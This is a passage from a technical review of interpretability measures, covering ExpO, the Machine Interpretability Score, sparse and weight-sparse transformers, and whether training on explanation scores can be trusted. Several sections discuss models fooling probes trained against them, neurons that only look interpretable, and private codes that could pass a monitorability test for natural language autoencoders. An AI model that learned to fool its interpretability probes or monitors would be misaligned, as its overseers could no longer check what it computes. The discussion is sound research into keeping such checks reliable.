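Here $N_x$ is a distribution of points around $x$, and a lower value is better. During training, ExpO draws $m$ points around each input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model with coefficients $\beta_x$ by least squares. The remaining error becomes a penalty:

$$\mathcal{R}(f,x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-\beta_x^{T}x'_j\big)^2$$

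The total loss is the usual prediction loss plus $\gamma\mathcal{R}$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. Gradients can pass through a least-squares fit, unlike the written explanations in Gao's loop, so training takes into account how changes to the network will alter the explanation.

Plumb and colleagues scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, then sampled points around each input from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 0.1 in testing. The size of this neighbourhood matters because their networks used leaky ReLUs, which make the output piecewise linear. A small enough neighbourhood around almost any input lies within one linear piece, where a linear explanation is perfect. The number of sampled points also matters, because a linear model with as many coefficients as points fits them exactly and the penalty is zero.

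A version that needs less compute varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, so it misses some interactions. For example, if the output is $x_1x_2$, it is linear in each feature separately, and the penalty is zero. When both features vary, no linear model captures the product of their deviations, which has a variance of $\sigma^4$. This variance is 0.0625 in the training neighbourhood, so the full version would penalise the interaction, but only 0.0001 in the test neighbourhood. Testing each neuron alone can similarly miss the signal in the constructed pair of neurons.

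Most of the datasets are regression problems from a public collection, with 392 to 1,993 examples each. A larger dataset, MSD, involves predicting the release year of about 515,000 songs. The table gives averages over 20 runs on unseen data. The fidelity error is for LIME, a common program that produces local linear explanations.

| Dataset | Prediction error, normal | Prediction error, ExpO | Fidelity error, normal | Fidelity error, ExpO | Fidelity error, one feature at a time |
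|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autompgs | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| winequality-red | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 |
| MSD | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 |

Fidelity improved in every case, by 28 to 92 per cent for the full version, and predictions got worse only on housing, by an amount well within the noise. On a seventh regression problem, which is almost linear, both errors were already tiny and fell further. Accuracy at predicting deaths from hospital records was 83.4 per cent with ExpO and 83.0 without. Predictions did not suffer partly because Plumb and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best predictions on validation data.

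The gains mostly carried over to MAPLE, another explainer, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data. Ordinary penalties on large weights had very little effect on fidelity, so making the networks generally simpler or smoother doesn't seem to be enough to improve it. But ExpO changed what the networks computed. On the housing data, they relied more on one measure of the residents' social status and less on taxes and access to roads.

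### Whether people found the explanations more useful

In the user study, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to raise a predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. They saw a normal network and an ExpO network side by side, each with an explanation of how much each change should move the price. Numbers replaced the feature names, so participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge of houses. Plumb and colleagues excluded six people who seemed to be clicking at random, which left 54 participants.

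Participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the normal network's, and 15 had no preference. A simple program that chose its steps from the explanations also did better with ExpO. Some who preferred the normal network seem to have benefited from its bad explanations, since an unexpected jump could land the price in the target range.

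Plumb and colleagues conclude that fidelity remains a good proxy for interpretability even after training on it. This is evidence against the view that any such measure stops working as soon as it becomes a target. However, their task was to predict how the output responds to a small change, which is nearly what fidelity measures. They also tested only one dataset and did not ask anyone to describe what the network was doing in general.

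ExpO is also limited evidence about neuron scores, because it scores the network's output. The output has to match the training labels, so the network can't satisfy the penalty by moving a difficult part of the answer somewhere else, as it could if the penalty applied to a hidden neuron, which has no label. ExpO also fits a new explanation for every input, so a network could follow a different linear rule around each of the 506 houses and still score perfectly. For a neuron, one description has to cover all text.

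### The Machine Interpretability Score

For single units, the closest thing to a trainable score comes from image networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated a test that researchers had previously run with people. A participant sees images that activate a unit most strongly ($E^+$) and least strongly ($E^-$). They then decide which of two new images, $q^+$ and $q^-$, belongs with the strong ones. The automated version uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between an image $q$ and a set $E$. Then

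$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-),\qquad p=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of a correct choice and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human results. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices, and guessing gives 0.5.

Across 767 units from nine networks, the correlation between the MIS and human performance was 0.80. With about 30 people per unit, noise in the human results would limit even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the MIS to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks. New participants found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder. None of these networks had been trained on the MIS, so the agreement might not hold for a network that was.

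The images come from the two ends of a unit's activation range, so the middle of the range doesn't affect the score. An alternative version uses the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which still ignores most images. The sizes of the activations matter only for ranking the images. Shrinking the constructed neuron's tail raised its simulation score but would leave its MIS unchanged.

The MIS is also hard to train on because it relies on ranking, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the same images selected, which gives no gradient. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest finding a differentiable approximation so that networks could be trained on it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had already raised the idea of optimising networks with an automated measure. No later paper appears to have trained a network on the MIS.

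Their own results suggest one way that training for the MIS might go wrong. While they trained a ResNet-50, its average MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Across 835 image networks, more accurate ones also tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Training for the MIS could therefore preserve the simple detectors and discourage the more complex ones.

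Such a trade-off may not be inevitable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested people on six vision transformers and found no correlation between interpretability and performance. It proposes training objectives that favour local activations, which are confined to a small part of the image, because these were associated with better results in the human tests. The 2023 paper looked for a similar relation in its own data but found no meaningful one. An objective based on locality could improve interpretability in some networks but only produce neater activation maps in others.

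### The dispute over training on interpretability

An early proposal, made in the discussion of a prize for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows), was to reward a network when people could study its neurons more easily and found more interesting things in them. The reply was that the network would simply develop neurons that look interesting. Preventing this would mean requiring those neurons to take part in the computation, and there was no good candidate for a definition of taking part.

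This objection applies to simulation scores. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with an average score of 0.15, and training adds 1,000 more that detect common words and score 0.95, but whose outputs connect to nothing. The average rises to 0.55, but the original computation is as hard to understand as before. The same discussion raised a harder case, in which the most efficient way to do a task is alien to people. An understandable network would then have to perform as well as the alien one, or developers would have a reason to prefer the alien one.

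Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, takes a more favourable view of using them during training. Its 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guesswork, in which developers find out afterwards what a model has learned. It proposes splitting each training update into labelled parts and choosing which to keep. In its example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang, and the developer keeps the maths and drops the slang. According to Goodfire, simply deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the model learns the slang another way, but other algorithms avoid this problem.

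The essay also addresses the common objection that training against a probe for unwanted behaviour teaches the model to fool the probe. Goodfire agrees that naive versions have this problem. In its own work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model rather than the model being trained. Goodfire reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model.

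This is encouraging, though it is the company's own account of its method. The method may also not transfer to explanation scores. A frozen copy prevents the trained model from earning reward by rearranging its own activations, so the model has to change what it writes. Training for readable neurons has to change the activations, so a frozen copy would defeat the purpose.

Another objection is that developers want interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, and training on it could spoil the check. Goodfire calls this a real tension. It suggests training with one set of tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with slower ones, such as language models that answer questions about activations. Goodfire describes all such solutions as hypothetical for now and concedes that tools based on the same assumption about how networks represent things may fail together.

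### Keeping a second measure out of training

A small calculation shows why the errors of the two measures matter. Let $q$ be how understandable a network really is, and let the training measure and the held-out one be

$$s_1=q+e_1,\qquad s_2=q+e_2$$

Suppose $q$ and both errors have mean 0 and variance 1, the errors are independent of $q$, and their correlation with each other is $\rho$. If all the quantities are normally distributed, networks chosen for a given $s_1$ have on average

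$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s_1]=\frac{s_1}{2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[s_2\mid s_1]=\frac{(1+\rho)\,s_1}{2}$$

A network with $s_1=3$ has a true quality of 1.5 on average. If the two measures' errors are independent, the held-out measure also averages 1.5, which shows that $s_1$ is too high. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.8$, the held-out measure averages 2.7 and wrongly appears to confirm $s_1$. Direct training could be worse than this kind of selection because it can produce larger errors than any found in ordinary networks.

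Explanation scores with different names can share the same errors. Van der Ben and colleagues compute four scores, but Gemini Flash judges the same explanation in each, so one misreading can affect all four. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate how well a concept's label matches the tokens that the concept promotes most, a measure that its training doesn't directly reward. Anyone who had trained on top-activating examples would learn little about weak effects from this measure, because it also covers only the top-ranked items.

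Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the right activation was identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the encoding and decoding worked, not that the descriptions were good. A private code would pass the same test. To guard against such a code, the developers of these autoencoders penalise the verbaliser during training for moving away from its initial writing style, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes. Neurons can't be kept close to a readable starting point in this way because they don't have one.

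A better candidate for a neuron score is a test like Paulo and Belrose's, which replaces many units at once and measures the effect on the network's predictions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) ran a version of this test on GPT-2 small with explanations from Neuron to Graph, which predict activations from stored patterns of tokens. No language model has to interpret a sentence, so this removes another shared source of error. The paper multiplies each simulated activation $s$ by a constant fitted to the real activation $a$:

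$$k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

This is the least-squares choice, and unlike Paulo and Belrose's quantile normalisation, it shrinks unreliable predictions. The simulated latents preserved more of the model's performance than a baseline using only pairs of adjacent tokens. However, token patterns will miss abstract features, so a low result could be due to the explanations rather than the network.

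A held-out measure also becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose between networks. If 20 networks are equally good and the measure's random error has a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 0.037 above its true value.

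## Transformers built to have few active neurons

Researchers can design a network in which only a few neurons are active at once, train it on text as usual rather than on a measure of explanation quality, and compute explanation scores afterwards. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model this way in *Sparse Transformer*. Its neurons scored much higher than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

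### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Its attention layers are ordinary, but each MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

$V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ are the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. As in a TopK dictionary, only the $K$ largest activations keep their values, and the rest become zero. Unlike a dictionary's units, these are the model's own neurons, so there is no reconstruction error that could contain some of the model's computation.

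The other setting, $M$, is the number of neurons in a layer divided by 256, the width of the residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, with $M$ from 1 to 64 and $K$ at 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. They chose $M=32$ and $K=8$ for their main tests because this was the sparsest setting with an acceptable number of dead neurons, which almost never fire.

The detection scores cover 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini explained each neuron from the contexts that activated it most strongly, then judged ten examples where the neuron was active and ten where it was silent.

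| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse ($M=32$, $K=8$) | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width ($M=32$) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same validation loss ($M=4$) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest ($M=1$) | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Guessing | – | 0.5 | – |

Width alone explains little of the gain. Korznikov and colleagues describe the sparse model's score of 0.866 as a 43 per cent improvement on 0.605, but it is about three and a half times as far above chance. They report a score for only one of the 28 sparse models, so it is unclear how the score depends on $K$.

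The scores may have risen because the strong activations are easier to describe, or because the weak ones that used to contradict the description are gone. Scoring the dense neurons again, with only their strongest activations counted as active, would help distinguish these explanations. Strong activations are also overrepresented among the active examples, since the chance of selecting an example is proportional to the strength of its activation.

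Korznikov and colleagues inspected another 20 neurons by hand, looking at contexts where each neuron's activation was near its peak, about half its peak and about a tenth of its peak. They found a specific concept for all 20, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story. If only 86 per cent of neurons were interpretable, a random sample of 20 would still all be interpretable about one time in twenty.

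A neuron's description doesn't always fit the contexts where it fires weakly. The "lesson" neuron's description does fit, since at a tenth of its peak the neuron still fires on phrases like "learned that". But one neuron in the fourth layer, described as marking the colon or dash just before a surprise is revealed, also fires weakly on "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

### What exact zeros remove

A LayerNorm after SoLU could restore the weak activations, but it cannot restore exact zeros. The constructed neuron's tail would become zero at every token where eight other neurons had larger activations, and no later layer could recover it.

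However, the cut-off varies by token. It is the eighth-largest activation at that token, so a weak activation is kept if fewer than eight others are larger. Setting the rest to exactly zero therefore removes the tail of weak activations that a neuron would otherwise have at nearly every token, but some weak activations remain at the few tokens where the neuron is in the top eight.

The sizes of the remaining activations can also carry information. A neuron could fire at 0.3 in past-tense stories and 0.2 in others, and a test that checks only whether it is active would score both the same. Korznikov and colleagues set one hunger-related neuron to minus five times its activation, which made "eat" and "ate" much less likely. But a ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, so this result is weak evidence about the sizes that occur naturally. A better test would be to fix every active neuron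 at its average value when active and measure the loss.

The information may also lie in which neurons fire together. TopK would delete the weak signals in the earlier two-neuron example, but a similar code can use strong ones. Suppose four neurons, A1, A2, B1 and B2, all respond to musical instruments. At each instrument, an irregular rule determines which A neuron fires. The B neuron with the same number fires if the story is in the past tense, and the other B neuron fires otherwise. Each neuron alone appears to fire on a random half of the instruments, but a later layer can compute the tense from whether the numbers match.

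All four neurons could score well with the explanation "musical instruments", because a small random sample of silent examples would seldom mention an instrument. This is only a hypothetical example, and the code would use two of the eight available places, which creates pressure against it during training. Many such codes are possible, though, because there are about $2^{89}$ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 8,192.

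The score also covers neither attention nor the residual stream. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, which all write to the same 256 coordinates, so their outputs must overlap. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, this would cause interference even between perfectly interpretable features. By the last MLP layer, up to 32 neurons from earlier layers have written to the stream at a given token. If 32 such outputs are equally strong and point in random directions, the interference along any one direction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32/256}\approx0.35$ times the strength of a single neuron's output.

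### Small circuits in the sparse model

Korznikov and colleagues partly tested combinations of neurons by looking for circuits, small groups of neurons that reproduce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They searched for a set of neurons that preserved this probability when every other MLP neuron was zero, and used two measures:

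$$F=\frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}},\qquad C=\frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

$P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons left on, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only those neurons turned off. Ideally $F$ is 1 and $C$ is 0. A circuit of 11 neurons gave $F=0.96$ and $C=0.20$. Across 16 prompts, 15 circuits reached $F=0.95$ within 50 neurons, and the median size was 12.

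A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons reached $F=0.96$, but turning them off left 90 per cent of the probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. Attention also stays on throughout, so a circuit could be small because attention performs much of the computation.

Their random baseline is not very informative either. Turning off 11 random neurons barely changed the probability of "eat", but at most about 1 per cent of a layer's neurons are ever active on a ten-token prompt. If the 11 came from the whole model, there was about a 90 per cent chance that none of them was active. Random *active* neurons would make a fairer comparison, as would circuits from the dense model with the same loss. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits in ordinary models already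 use relatively few neurons, though still too many for a person to interpret easily.

### The price in width

The sparse model has eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Across the 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K)=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. They consider this feasible for larger models, but nobody has tested the formula beyond models of this size. At $M=64$ and $K=8$, 23 per cent of the neurons were dead, so some of the extra width was already wasted.

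They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Its normalised error was 0.078, but each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to body parts and expressions of time, among other things. Two layers can therefore compute nearly the same function even when the neurons in one are much harder to explain.

Dictionaries fitted afterwards only partly recovered the sparse neurons. The cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest dictionary vector averaged 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.46 for a sparse autoencoder.

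### Sparse connections instead of sparse activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections that the Sparse Transformer leaves dense. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, including those in the attention layers. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. They restricted activations much less, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

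Their evidence comes from circuits rather than explanation scores. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well with all activations outside it fixed at their means. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code, and removing them badly harmed performance.

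The most convincing result is a correct prediction about the full model. One circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did close nested lists incorrectly on such lists. The size of the activation encodes the nesting depth, so an explanation that only covers when the activation is on or off would miss what it does.

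The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Some concepts are still spread over several neurons. Removing weights after training may not help. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found slightly larger circuits in pruned image models than in the originals.

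A researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme replicated the smaller circuits, most clearly on two of three tasks, but found that they could misrepresent the model. The post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, describes a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Part of the problem was normalisation, which amplified the few remaining signals when most of the network was off. The Sparse Transformer also uses normalisation, so its circuits might benefit from the same effect.

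Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used ablation to test explanations of single weights. A language model wrote a rule for when a weight matters, and they turned the weight off wherever the rule didn't apply. They then computed the share of the loss that this recovered, a measure researchers also use for dictionaries. A good rule also had to recover little of the loss when reversed.

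In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had a short rule that reliably passed on fresh text, as did 9.6 per cent in a second sparse model. The figure was 1.5 per cent for the second model's dense counterpart and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M. On the text used to write the rules, the two dense models had reached 12 to 13 per cent, so testing only on that text would have greatly overstated their results.

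Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied TopK to the residual stream in all but the last two layers. In their largest model, with 64 of 2,048 coordinates active, perplexity rose from 9.3 to 11.6. They call the model's accuracy on standard tests competitive, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 64 to 33 per cent, and guessing would score about 25 per cent. Constraining more of the network may therefore harm performance much more than constraining the MLP neurons alone.

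### Choosing a design by its score

The Sparse Transformer's training did not reward its explanation score, so gradient descent did not push the model to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes or the choice of examples. It did push the model to work around the sparsity constraint. Information that helps to predict text but does not fit into eight activations can be encoded in their sizes, their combinations or attention, and a high explanation score would not reveal this.

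Researchers can still select designs by score, as they do with dictionaries. Choosing the best of 35 models is weak optimisation, equivalent to about five yes-or-no decisions, but the effect accumulates as more researchers build on the designs that scored well. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that less sparse TopK dictionaries tend to get lower detection scores. If the same holds for neurons, choosing $K$ by detection score would favour ever smaller values, even if more of the computation moved into parts of the network that nobody scores.

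The replication of OpenAI's work includes a small example of this. Its author switched from fixing unused nodes at their mean to setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits for the same performance. The author later thought that using the mean might have given more faithful circuits, although these circuits would have needed about 100 nodes even to match a pronoun to a name.

A structural constraint is probably safer than training on the score, but it offers little protection against problems that the score also misses. Detection ignores the sizes of activations, and TopK does not constrain the sizes of those it keeps. A more demanding test would run the Sparse Transformer's layers on simulated activations, as Paulo and Belrose did with a transcoder. False activations would probably be a problem in this test too. If GPT-4o-mini made errors equally often on active and silent examples,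 and did no better on single tokens, it would wrongly activate about 1,100 neurons per layer at each token, alongside at most eight correctly activated ones. A stronger simulator might do much better. If it failed, reconstruction error could not be the cause, because the test would not use a dictionary.
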